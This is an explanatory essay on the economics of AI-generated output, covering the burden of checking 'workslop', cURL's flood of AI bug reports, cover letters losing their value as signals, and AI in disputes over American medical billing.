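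The number of readers matters even for good reports, because each reader who doesn't trust the sender has to check the work again. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper about AI study materials at a university, uses the term "judgement burden" for the effort learners must spend separating usable AI output from unusable output before learning from it. This burden is much lighter if the teacher has checked the text before releasing it. In a class of 200, one hour of careful checking by the teacher can replace up to 200 hours of less careful checking by students. The paper also argues that weaker students are the least able to carry this burden, so unchecked material shifts the benefit of AI towards stronger students. Something similar probably happens in offices, where new employees are the least able to spot errors.

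Recipients of AI output resent having to check it, and not only because of the time it takes. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 19 per cent, described AI moving work to them instead of removing it. One called it disrespectful when a colleague's message takes longer to understand than it took to create. Others had already asked an AI a question before asking a person, who then sent them an AI's answer.

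Labelling AI text does not necessarily help. Fourteen respondents complained about colleagues who send AI text with a note asking the reader to verify it. The note is honest, but it leaves all the checking to the reader.

Who sends workslop to whom may also matter. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports that 40 per cent of it passes between peers, 18 per cent goes from staff up to their managers, and 16 per cent comes down from managers or people above them. A manager can send a bad report back, but an employee who receives one from her manager mostly has to make sense of it.

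Axios fairly objects in *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* that employees were writing poor memos and slide decks well before AI. Respondents in technology, healthcare and professional services reported the most workslop, and professional services includes consulting, which was already known for long slide decks before 2022. Twenty extra minutes on top of an hour and a half is about what one would expect if AI had made an old habit somewhat worse.

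### Why managers wave polished work through

A manager who receives an unchecked report can check it, send it back or approve it. In an essay for a research centre at the University of Hong Kong, the economists Fahn and Li argue that AI pushes managers towards approval. Length, polish and coherence used to be useful but imperfect signs of effort, because they were tedious to fake. AI produces them with almost no effort, so managers now learn little from them and must check the claims to find out whether they are true. Fahn and Li call this burden an "evaluation tax". Managers who are short of time are tempted to avoid it by approving whatever looks good without checking it.

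Fahn and Li's example is a 237-page report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government. It contained apparent AI errors, including references to nonexistent papers and a misattributed legal quotation, and in October 2025 the firm agreed to refund part of its fee. Several people at Deloitte had presumably handled the report before the client received it. Fahn and Li acknowledge that its broad conclusions may have been defensible. That makes the case more typical, because a reader who agrees with a conclusion has little reason to look up the footnotes.

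*The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes the same habit from the workers' side. Many workplaces assume that if the finished piece is adequate, somebody did adequate work to make it. Colleagues could still question a message that didn't sound like its sender, but the effort or attention behind a task became an issue mainly when something went wrong. As a result, a worker who skipped the check and got lucky looked the same as one who did it.

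Paying people to be careful ought to solve this, but in a formal model Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, show why AI can make that more expensive. A worker chooses between careful work, which always succeeds, and passable work, which succeeds with probability *q*. The firm sees only whether the result succeeded, and it can't fine the worker for failure, so the best it can do is pay a wage *w* for success and nothing otherwise. If careful work costs the worker *H* in effort and passable work costs *L′*, he chooses to be careful only if

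w ≥ (H − L′) / (1 − q)

Suppose careful work takes a worker effort worth 10 and always succeeds, while passable work takes effort worth 6 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If the firm pays only for success, it must pay at least 10 to get careful work. Now suppose AI reduces the effort to 8 for careful work and 2 for passable work. Both are easier, but the firm must pay at least 15 to get careful work, because choosing passable work now saves the worker 6 instead of 4. Some firms will decide that passable work is good enough.

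The result depends on AI helping more with passable work than with careful work. If it helped equally with both, the wage would not change, and if it helped more with careful work, the wage would fall. An experiment by Chen, Gong and colleagues gives the assumption some support. AI help improved work quickly at first and then made further effort less rewarding, and the professionals gave up some final quality to save time. But tools that trace a claim to its source or rerun a calculation make careful work easier, so the wage might fall at a firm that bought them.

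Employers could also reward the checking itself. When *Delegation and Verification Under AI* adds this reward to its model, workers who are moderately good at checking but had little reason to do it start checking, and fewer of them produce worse work than they would have without AI. The effect varies by worker, and the employer must be able to see how much checking took place.

Fahn and Li would go further and make catching subtle errors a route to promotion. They also suggest agreeing on specifications and tests before anyone generates the work, which they say capable software teams already do. In *The Verification Shift* (2026), from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, Fahn and his colleague Jie Gong warn against giving the checking to junior staff, because a reviewer has to understand the work well enough to challenge it. Good checking therefore takes up the time of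 the most experienced people, who have the least time to spare.

A Glean survey gives some support for measuring quality as well as productivity. Where employers measured only productivity, 74 per cent of workers admitted at least one careless or evasive habit with AI, compared with 64 per cent where employers measured both. The difference is modest, and the list of habits includes using unapproved tools, which has little to do with checking. The difference may also arise because careful employers hire careful people.

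None of this work measures how well a report's polish indicated its quality inside firms before AI. If managers were already approving polished reports without reading them, they have lost less because of AI than Fahn and Li assume.

### cURL, where somebody had to read everything

cURL is a free program that moves data across the internet. Its maintainers, the people responsible for accepting changes to it, have to read every report of a security flaw, whereas a manager can usually get away with approving a report unread. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Ignoring one genuine report could do great harm, so *L* in the break-even rule is enormous.

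From 2019 cURL paid a bounty to people who found real flaws. This worked well for years, and cURL paid a little over $90,000 for 81 genuine problems, about $1,100 each. Then AI made it easy to write something that looked like a security report. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI slop and that only about 5 per cent of all reports had turned out to be genuine.

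Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. One report in twenty was genuine, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours per real flaw. Even 30 hours of expert time is probably worth more than the $1,100 reward. Some members of the security team had only about three hours a week for cURL, so one bad report could use up all of that time.

Stenberg tried several ways of making senders do their own checking. LWN, a news site covering free software, reports that he added a form asking people whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He had also considered a fee that honest reporters would get back, which would have moved some of the work of checking onto senders, but he thought it hostile for an open project.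 *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that bug-bounty payments would stop on 31 January.

By April the slop had gone. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15 to 16 per cent of reports described genuine vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as in 2024, and that many of the others pointed to real but less serious bugs. Almost every report involved AI. He also listed more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, whose developers had told him they saw the same trend.

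cURL ended its bounty within weeks of better AI arriving, so it is hard to say which of the two stopped the slop reports. The project reopened its old reporting channel in March, without payment according to the software company Pinggy. The number of reports then doubled, although removing a reward should reduce it. In *New problem*, an article in the Swedish electronics publication etn.se, Stenberg said the main reason was better tools.

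The workslop survey dates from the summer of 2025 and the botsitting survey from the following winter, so both may be out of date. The best evidence for this comes from cURL, where the number of reports the team must read to find one real flaw fell from about twenty to six or seven within a year. A new survey would probably find less workslop of the plainly worthless kind.

The work at cURL still grew. In later posts, including *ignore the slop*, Stenberg says that the project receives more than one report a day, four or five times the 2024 rate, and that he spends nearly all his time on them. The AI-written reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines, but they now often include a working demonstration of the problem, which makes checking easier. A genuine report also takes longer to handle than a false one, because someone has to write the fix, find out when the flaw first appeared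 and draft a public notice.

Even good AI tools produce some false alarms that people have to check. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with a reputation for finding security flaws, used it to scan cURL's code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues spent several hours checking them and concluded that only one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that cURL's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

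AI has replaced much of the work cURL wasted on made-up reports with a larger amount of useful work, fixing real flaws, which protects everyone who uses the program. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, and Stenberg's wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He would like the companies that build cURL into their products to pay for more developers, but he doesn't expect many of them to do it.

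## Cheaper output, more of it, and signals that stop working

The AI-written reports that cURL receives got better during 2026, but its maintainers ended up busier, partly because better tools brought in more reports. Something similar tends to happen whenever a kind of writing becomes quicker to produce. People write more of it, and each piece has to be longer or more polished to look respectable, but readers have no more time than before.

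As in the example of the two reports, the writer can still save time while her colleagues lose it. They can skim instead, but then they give an important report the same five minutes as a pointless one.

The economist John Cochrane applies this to his own newspaper columns in Chicago Booth's *I'm Ready to Be Automated*. A column takes time to write and time to read, and AI reduces only the writing time. He is otherwise fairly cheerful about AI. Printing made books cheaper, and people bought so many more that bookselling grew. Commentary might grow the same way. But his inbox is already full, and he suspects AI may be more useful for digesting text than for producing more of it. He repeats a joke in which Joe's AI turns four bullet points into a PowerPoint presentation, and Jane's AI turns it back into four bullet points.

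LinkedIn reported 45 per cent more job applications in 2025 than a year earlier. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) reports that many people attribute the rise largely to generative AI. Scientific journals and conferences have seen a similar surge in submissions.

Household appliances had the same effect on housework. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked why American housewives still worked such long hours once they had washing machines and vacuum cleaners. The sociologist Joann Vanek compared time-use surveys and found that full-time housewives worked about 52 hours a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. Part of Cowan's answer is that standards rose. Families changed shirts more often once washing them took little effort, and they vacuumed carpets every week instead of beating them outdoors once or twice a year. The other part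 is that housewives took over work that others had done. Men and children had carried water and beaten carpets, and many families had sent their laundry out or paid a laundress. The machines made it possible for one woman to do all of it alone.

Cowan thought household appliances were useful. With them, a housewife in 1950 could keep her family as clean by herself as a household with several servants had a century earlier. But the gain went into higher standards, such as cleaner shirts, instead of free time. An office worker has less choice about meeting a rising standard than a housewife did. The housewife could vacuum less if she didn't mind what the neighbours thought, but someone who sends a plain job application when everybody else sends a polished one may not get the job.

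### What a cover letter used to prove

Employers read a cover letter partly for its content and partly as evidence that the applicant took trouble over it. That trouble is a signal, meaning something that takes effort or money to produce and from which others can therefore judge the quality of whoever produced it. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when such a signal is informative, using education as his example. Good candidates must be able to produce it with less effort or money than bad ones, by enough that only the good ones bother.

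Suppose two people apply to build a client's website. Hana's work would be worth $500 to the client and Ben's $300, but the client can't tell who is better. Both ask for the same fee, and getting the job is worth $100 to either of them. If the applications look alike, the client picks at random, so each can expect $50 on average. A letter that addresses the client's actual problem takes Hana an hour, which she values at $20. Ben doesn't know the field, so the same letter would take him six hours, or $120.

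Hana writes the letter because $20 of effort raises her chance of being hired from even to certain, a gain worth $50. Ben could get back to an even chance by writing one too, but he would spend $120 of effort for the same $50 gain. So only Hana writes one, and the client can safely hire whoever sent it without understanding the technical part. Then AI becomes able to write either letter for $1.

| | Letters by hand | Letters by AI |
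|---|---|---|
| Cost of a tailored letter, Hana | $20 | $1 |
| Cost of a tailored letter, Ben | $120 | $1 |
| Who sends one | Hana | Both |
| Hana's average gain | $80 | $49 |
| Ben's average gain | $0 | $49 |
| Average value of the work to the client | $500 | $400 |

The letter stops working as a signal as soon as Ben can produce one for less than $50. The AI's letters may well be better than Hana's, but that makes no difference because the client wasn't paying for the quality of the writing.

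Losing a signal can also be a good thing. Hana's hour produced only the information that she was worth hiring. If Ben's work were worth $480 instead of $300, hiring at random would cost the client $10 on average and save the applicants $18 of letter-writing. The harm from AI letters therefore depends on how much the applicants' work differs in value and whether the client has another way to tell them apart.

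### The Freelancer.com studies

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where clients post one-off jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a short written proposal. It used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job post, and click data to measure how long the freelancer had spent on the proposal.

Before AI writing tools spread, the proposals worked like Hana's letter. Freelancers who put in more effort wrote better-tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job. Clients valued tailoring enough that a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250.

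In April 2023 the site added a button that wrote freelancers' proposals for them. Among proposals written with the button, the more tailored ones now tended to have taken less effort. After AI writing became common, tailoring no longer predicted whether a freelancer would finish the job, and clients became much less willing to pay for tailoring.

The study's best-known numbers come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before the AI tools, then removed the proposals, so that clients in the model saw only bids and profile information. These clients hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and freelancers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often, and wages fell by 5 per cent. Nobody has observed these changes on Freelancer.com. They are estimates of what would happen if proposals carried no information and nothing else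 changed.

Price explains part of the reshuffle in the model. Able freelancers tended to have somewhat higher costs, so when clients had little except price to go on, they lost work to cheaper, weaker rivals. Clients ended up about as well off as before, because lower prices made up for the worse work. Freelancers' surplus (what they gain from the work beyond what it costs them) fell by 4 per cent, even though they no longer spent any time on proposals. Total surplus fell by only 1 per cent, but the best freelancers lost a lot.

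Cui and colleagues measured what happened after the button was introduced. Their data covered more than five million applications for over 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from January to September 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a callback, meaning a private chat started by the client, fell by 52 per cent, and the link with a job offer disappeared. Clients turned to work histories instead, and the link between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which reflects past jobs and reviews, rose by 22 per cent.

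The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by about half among clients who had hired on the site before, and by a little over a quarter among those who hadn't. It weakened by 70 per cent for letters written with the button, but also by 36 per cent for letters written without it. Some people who didn't use the button were presumably using ChatGPT, which had been available since the previous November, so the "before" period already contained some AI letters. The full drop since 2022 may therefore be larger than 52 per cent.

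Yet Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs clients filled, how many jobs freelancers completed, or how much clients paid. This fits poorly with the simulated 5 per cent fall in wages, but the two results are compatible. The button wrote only about 17 per cent of letters, while in the simulation all letters are worthless, and five months may be too short for wages to move. Still, the finding suggests that the 19 and 14 per cent figures are close to a worst case.

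Work histories may not be able to replace letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics a client can see on a profile, including reputation, explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. If that is right, clients who rely on reputation learn little about who is good and pass over newcomers who have no history.

Most people who used the button sent its letter with few or no changes. They were more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing it. A one-standard-deviation increase in editing time was associated with a gain equal to two-thirds of the average offer rate. This compares applications by the same person, so the result isn't just due to diligent people editing more. But people could be taking more care over the jobs that suit them.

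In Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that clients use live conversations, live tests and trial contracts to find out who is good. With a trial contract, the client pays someone to do the first tenth of a job and then decides about the rest. These methods would probably work better than letters ever did, but they take the client's time, and about 60 applications can arrive within a few minutes of a job going up. The hour that Ben and Hana save on letters becomes an hour of interviewing. A client who uses an AI to sort the applications instead has to account for its tendency to favour text it wrote itself.

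### Job posts that nobody meant

AI has weakened employers' signals in the same way. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, analysed an experiment in which an online labour market offered randomly chosen new employers an AI first draft of their job post. Those employers were 19 per cent more likely to post a job and spent 44 per cent less time writing it, but they did not make more hires. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that each post was 15 per cent less likely to lead to a hire, which almost exactly cancels the extra posts (1.19 × 0.85 is about 1.01).

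Some of the extra job posts came from employers who only wanted to see who was available. Before AI, a long, detailed post usually took time to write, so applicants could assume the employer was serious. AI drafts were all about the same length, and the posts employers had spent the least time on attracted more applicants. The drafts were also vaguer. An employer who might once have asked for four years of Python now asked for an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering.

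*More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that employers without the tool spent about eight minutes on a post, so the tool saved its users three or four. Jobseekers sent employers who had the tool 106,565 more applications, which comes to nearly 9,000 hours at only five minutes each. The paper found no sign that these applicants were worse than usual, so poor candidates don't explain the missing hires. The later version estimates jobseekers' losses per post at six times the value of the time employers saved.

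The experiment ran in the summer of 2023 with GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A current model would probably ask employers which programming languages they need, and that might make the job posts less vague. It wouldn't stop employers who don't intend to hire from posting jobs, because a better tool makes it even easier to post one on a whim.

### When both sides buy the same tool

A client and an applicant both want a good match, but in a dispute over money, whatever one side wins the other loses. AI can make both sides of such a dispute busier without helping either.

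Suppose a hospital and an insurer disagree about $100 on a bill. With clerks on both sides, they split it evenly. AI software costs $10 per dispute. If only one side has it, that side gets $80 of the $100, and if both have it, they split the money evenly again. Each cell below lists the hospital's result first, then the insurer's.

| | Insurer without AI | Insurer with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital without AI** | $50, $50 | $20, $70 |
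| **Hospital with AI** | $70, $20 | $40, $40 |

The hospital is $20 better off with the software whether or not the insurer buys it, and the same is true for the insurer. So both buy it and end up with $40 each, instead of the $50 they would each have had if neither had bought it. Each still receives half of the disputed money, but $20 has gone to the software companies.

The result changes if the software also replaces clerks. If it saves each side $15 of labour per dispute, both end up with $55 and are better off than they were before the race. But software that halves the cost of each round of argument saves nothing if it leads to twice as many rounds.

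### American medical billing

Something similar has been happening between American hospitals and insurers. Insurers typically pay hospitals for an inpatient stay by category, and the categories come in tiers. A second diagnosis on the record, such as anaemia after a birth, can move the stay into a tier that pays more. The bill therefore depends on what the doctor writes down as well as on the treatment.

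Hospitals now use "ambient scribes", programs that listen to consultations and write the notes, and coding software that searches the notes for conditions the hospital can bill for. They also use AI to draft requests and appeals to insurers, which use AI to sort the requests and review claims. In January 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates such tools, brought together senior people from hospitals, insurers and software companies. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports that they thought AI was raising the amounts hospitals bill and had not yet lowered the cost of the system as a whole.

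Saved time is a small part of why hospitals buy scribes. PHTI estimates that scribes save each physician about two hours per year. According to HIT Consultant, one hospital system in the report billed 5 per cent more visits at the highest level after introducing scribes, and its revenue rose by more than $1,000 per provider per month. To match that revenue, each of the two hours would have to be worth more than $6,000. Even if scribes save ten times as much time as PHTI estimates, the extra billing is probably worth more than the time.

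#### How much more hospitals bill

Most of the spending figures come from insurers. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed claims to Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. It measured coding intensity, here the share of hospital stays billed as complex. That share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent at the tenth of hospitals where it grew most, and from 51.2 to 55.4 per cent at the others.

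Their most specific evidence concerns anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. In the hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0 to 12.3 per cent of maternity stays, while transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. One insurer then audited a hospital system where the diagnosis had reached 23.5 per cent and found that fewer than a fifth of the cases met the clinical criteria.

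The audit is the strongest evidence here, although the insurer that would have to pay carried it out and chose the system because it stood out. The comparison with transfusions is weaker because doctors usually treat milder anaemia with iron, so a hospital that began to record mild cases properly would show the same pattern.

The evidence that AI caused the rise is mostly timing. Wennberg and colleagues had no record of which hospitals used AI, and they date its significant spread to 2024 and 2025. But in the fast-growing hospitals, the complex share had already reached 54.2 per cent by the last quarter of 2023, when more than half of the eventual rise had happened. Those hospitals also started well below the others, so about two-thirds of their rise only brought them level with where the others ended up. They may have been correcting years of careless record-keeping, with or without AI.

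Still, they did overtake the others. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), Razia Hashmi, an executive at the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, asks why one of two similar hospitals with similar patients would pull ahead of the other. She thinks inflated coding is a likelier explanation than correct coding, though she allows for some of each. The September 2026 analysis she was defending puts the extra cost at $942 million over two years. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), billing companies reply that their tools correct years of under-documentation and that the billing system is to blame.

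In March, BCBSA had projected the national cost at about $2.3 billion ($663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care). HFMA (2026) notes that this total covers about three years, or less than $1 billion a year. PHTI cites an estimate of $350 billion a year for all administrative waste in American health care. AI billing is therefore a minor cost so far, and Fortune (2026) reports that labour and supplies still account for more of the increase in medical costs.

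#### The hospitals' reply and the insurers' tools

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives other reasons for the rise. Patients are older and have more chronic illness, and simple procedures have moved out of hospitals, leaving the harder cases. The standard measure of how sick hospital patients are rose by about 5 per cent between 2019 and 2024. These trends probably explain much of the rise at ordinary hospitals. They don't explain why the rise was three times as fast at one hospital in ten as at the rest, though sorting hospitals by growth guarantees that some group will show fast growth.

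The association also accuses insurers of using automated rules to pay for a cheaper category than the hospital billed, without opening the medical record. Hospitals then have to appeal, and the insurer often reverses its decision. Insurers also upcode. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for older people who are sicker, and the association cites a 2025 finding by Congress's advisers on Medicare that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments. That is about seventeen times the amount insurers blame on AI in hospitals.

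Prior authorization, the requirement that a doctor get the insurer's approval before a treatment, is the clearest example of the extra rounds. According to PHTI, it is not busy work, because it may cut medical and drug spending by as much as 5 per cent. Each submission costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. Providers use AI to draft requests and appeals, and insurers use it to sort them. Several people at the workshop described "bot wars" in which automated messages multiply the correspondence on a single request. One provider complained that the review queue keeps growing because bots can keep asking questions indefinitely.

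Insurers and hospitals both still expect AI to save them money. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, projects savings from AI of nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA projects about $400 million. Both forecasts could come true while total spending rises, because some of one company's savings may be money the other fails to collect. PHTI found no evidence yet that AI lowers the average cost of a claim when the price of the AI is included. In *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers*, published by Becker's, Sachin Jain, who runs the insurer SCAN Group, calls the contest "absolute madness" and says he would rather both sides worked on the experience of care.

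This evidence fits the payoff table only roughly. Workshop participants can report what they have noticed, but a workshop can't measure how many rounds each request took before and after AI, and nobody seems to have published that figure. The two sides also aren't evenly matched. HIT Consultant notes that when insurers respond to AI-assisted billing by cutting payments across the board, the cuts may fall hardest on small and rural providers that never bought the software. Patients and employers also pay part of the cost through higher premiums.

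Changing the rules seems to help more than speeding up disputes. According to AJMC (2026), insurers that agreed to simplify prior authorization dropped 11 per cent of their requirements in 2025, which meant 6.5 million fewer requests. At a combined cost to both sides of $60 to $80 per request, that would save $390 million to $520 million even if every request had gone through in one round. AI can also help prevent denials and appeals. In a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, a tool that checks drug requests against the insurer's rules reduced appeals by 88 per cent and denials for missing information by 68 per cent, though these figures come from the company behind the tool and the trial was narrow.

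### People whom the paperwork kept out

Tedious paperwork also keeps out people with a good case, and easier writing lets them in. In *More, but Worse*, the AI drafts brought significantly more applications to employers from non-English-speaking countries, while employers from English-speaking countries saw no change. On Freelancer.com, the people who had written the most generic letters improved the most. Some of them may be good programmers who write poor English, for whom the old letter was an unfair test.

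An experiment with older software supports this more directly. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) describes how an online labour market gave randomly chosen jobseekers a program that corrected errors in their résumés. In the published version, which covers nearly half a million people, those with the program were hired 8 per cent more often and at 10 per cent higher wages. Employers were no less satisfied with them, whereas we would expect lower satisfaction if the program had hidden who was bad at the job.

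That program, though, fixed spelling and made sentences clearer, while the jobseeker still had to supply the content. The Freelancer.com button supplied the content as well. An employer learns more from a clear description of what somebody has done than from a tailored letter that anybody can get by pressing a button. The same researchers expected that even error correction would probably "ruin" writing as a signal, but their data showed no loss to employers from it.

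Whether it helps to make paperwork easier to produce depends largely on whether the paperwork was testing anything relevant. Galdin and Silbert estimate a correlation of 0.55 between how well a proposal on Freelancer.com fitted the job and how able its writer was, so those proposals were a relevant test. By contrast, a patient's skill at writing appeals has nothing to do with whether she needs the treatment.

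PHTI reports that insurers at first refuse about one request in ten, and that in Medicare Advantage people appeal only 12 per cent of refusals and win 82 per cent of those appeals. At those rates, insurers would refuse about 100 of every 1,000 requests, and people would appeal 12 and win 10. If AI made appealing so easy that people contested the other 88 too, those cases would presumably be weaker, because people appeal when they expect to win. If they succeeded half as often, 36 more patients would get their treatment. At $60 to $80 a round, the extra appeals would cost $150 to $200 for each refusal overturned, which is low compared with the price of most treatments that need an insurer's permission.

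So the same increase in volume that wastes jobseekers' time could, in medical appeals, correct many wrong refusals, and a remedy for one may harm the other. Wiles suggests charging employers ten cents or a dollar for each AI-drafted job post, to discourage people who aren't really hiring. A small fee could limit volume as the tedium of writing once did, without testing anybody's English. A fee on medical appeals would deter some patients who can't spare the money, and many of them would have won.

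## Whether automating a pointless process keeps it alive

Critics of office automation argue that it can preserve useless work by making it less of a burden. Staff put up with a pointless report until it takes so many hours that somebody complains, and then a manager gets rid of it. If software writes the report in ten minutes, nobody complains, so nobody asks what it is for. People keep producing it and add pages because doing so takes little effort. The underlying problem, such as a rule that has lost its purpose, remains, and nobody has much reason to look for it.

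This entrenchment argument is much older than generative AI, and it is easier to judge with numbers.

### The monthly report

Suppose a company's staff spend 720 hours a year writing a monthly report that nobody acts on, and its managers spend 120 hours reading it. Abolishing the report would take a one-time 200 hours, because somebody has to find out who asked for it, make sure no auditor relies on it, and persuade the department that produces it. Then the company buys an AI tool. Writing the report now takes 120 hours a year, and managers spend 60 hours reading AI summaries instead of the full text.

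| Hours | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, per year | 720 | 120 |
| Reading, per year | 120 | 60 |
| **Total per year** | **840** | **180** |
| Abolishing the report, once | 200 | 200 |
| Time until abolition pays for itself | 3 months | 13 months |

A manager who has to show a gain within the budget year would abolish the handwritten report and keep the automated one, although nobody needs either. A manager who looked two years ahead would still abolish the automated report, because it takes 360 hours over two years. So the example depends on people being short-sighted, or on nobody bothering to examine a report that takes only 180 hours a year.

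Keeping the automated report also does little harm. Suppose that without AI the company would have spent 2,720 hours on the report over three more years and then abolished it. The automated report would have to run for more than 15 years to take up that much time. AI leaves the company worse off within a few years only if the company would otherwise have abolished the report soon.

This changes if the report also takes work that nobody records. Suppose 40 suppliers each spend ten hours a year collecting figures for it. The report then takes 1,240 hours a year by hand and 580 with AI, but the company counts only 840 and 180. A manager who abolished the manual report to save 840 hours would also save the suppliers 400 hours without knowing it. If the company automates the report instead, the suppliers go on collecting figures. If the company would otherwise have abolished the report after a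 year, automating it does more harm than good after about two and a half years.

Time sheets also miss delay. *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) mentions an insurance company where an application spent 22 days in process but people worked on it for only 17 minutes. An AI that did those 17 minutes of work instantly would leave the customer waiting almost as long. Writing a report faster also doesn't help if the report distorts decisions. For example, if it ranks sales staff by the number of calls they make, they may start phoning people who won't buy anything.

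It is harder to argue that automated processes survive because they take little work if they also tend to grow. If the company in the example produces its report every week, the work rises to 780 hours a year, nearly as much as the monthly report took by hand, and somebody will probably complain again. Growth can go unnoticed for long only if the extra hours fall on people who have no say, such as the suppliers, whose 400 hours would become more than 1,700.

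### Whether cost ever got rid of useless work

The example also assumes that companies abolish useless work once it becomes expensive. Older writing on the subject gives several reasons to doubt this.

In an article subtitled "Don't Automate, Obliterate", the management consultant Michael Hammer argued that American companies had gained so little from their heavy spending on computers because they used them to speed up old procedures, which he called "paving the cow paths". Companies had designed many of these procedures to cope with a shortage of information. By 1990 information was plentiful, but companies had kept the procedures and built them into their software. *The New Industrial Engineering*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review at about the same time, drew on research at nineteen companies and also argued for combining computers with the redesign of work.

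Hammer's main example is the Ford department that paid suppliers. It employed more than 500 people in North America, and Ford planned to cut about a fifth of them by tidying up the work and installing new computers. Then managers found that Mazda did the same job with five people. Even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford's department was about five times as big as it needed to be. Its clerks spent most of their time on cases where the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice disagreed. Ford stopped using invoices. Instead, a clerk at the loading dock looked up each delivery in a database and accepted it only if it matched an order, and the computer then prepared the cheque. Ford needed 75 per cent fewer people wherever it did this.

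Somebody had to make sure that Ford paid only for goods it had received, so the old work there wasn't busy work. But faster computers would have made the clerks quicker at sorting out avoidable mismatches.

Hammer has a better example of pure busy work. An insurance company's regional offices had long sent a series of reports to headquarters, where staff filed them and never used them. The reports survived without automation because the people who wrote them believed that somebody read them, and the people who filed them didn't have to write them. A process only gets dropped for being too much work if those doing the work know it is useless and can stop it, or can complain to someone who can.

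Hammer was selling redesign to companies, and he picked cases where it had worked. But he also wrote that "no one in an organization wants reengineering" because it disrupts everything they are used to, so it needs determined support from the top. At least one of Ford's suppliers kept printing invoices after Ford stopped accepting them, then threw them away and used the record of them to check its payments.

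The historian C. Northcote Parkinson had a more cynical explanation for why expensive work survives. His essay *Parkinson's Law* (1955), written for *The Economist*, is best known for the remark that work expands to fill the time available. In it, an overworked official asks for two assistants rather than a colleague of equal rank, who would be a rival. The assistants soon need assistants too. Seven people now do what one did before, and they keep one another busy by passing drafts around. In the end the official strikes out everybody's changes and sends the reply he would have written alone.

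If Parkinson is right, useless work benefits the official who controls it because it justifies his staff, so he would not want to abolish it however much it cost. Parkinson's evidence was that between 1914 and 1928 the number of officials at the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, rose from 2,000 to 3,569 while the number of large warships in service fell from 62 to 20. He considered the objection that submarines and aircraft had made the navy more complicated to run. He answered that the number of officials and clerks in the dockyards, where the technical work was done, had risen only half as fast. The essay is partly a joke and includes a mock formula, and Parkinson chose years that suited his argument.

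Other procedures survive because outsiders expect them. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organisations adopt procedures to look responsible to investors, courts and governments, whether or not the procedures help them do their work. One of their examples is the economic analysis that accompanies a business plan. Perhaps nobody reads or believes it, but it reassures investors, and if the plan fails, the managers can show that they were careful. Such organisations tend to keep their official procedures separate from their daily work and avoid checking too closely whether the procedures do anything.

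For a company in this position, the main consequence of abolishing the report might be a refused loan instead of 200 hours of work. The company would keep the report whether it took 840 hours a year or 180, so AI saves 660 hours a year without making the report more likely to survive. Meyer and Rowan also declined to say whether such procedures are bad for society overall. They thought a show of good faith might make people work harder behind the scenes.

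Useless work often survived for a long time without automation. The more often this happened, the weaker the case against automating it, because an organisation that would have kept producing a pointless report anyway at least saves the hours spent on it.

### Rituals that a language model can perform

The sociologist Marion Fourcade and the political scientist Henry Farrell apply a similar idea to AI in *Large Language Models Will Upend Human Rituals* (2024). They argue that organisations depend on small ceremonies such as reference letters, end-of-year reports and mandatory statements. These call for the expected phrases with slight variations, which language models are very good at producing. In *There's a killer app for Large Language Models*, a Programmable Mutter post about the article, Farrell compares the models to prayer wheels, which Buddhists spin to repeat a prayer without speaking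 it.

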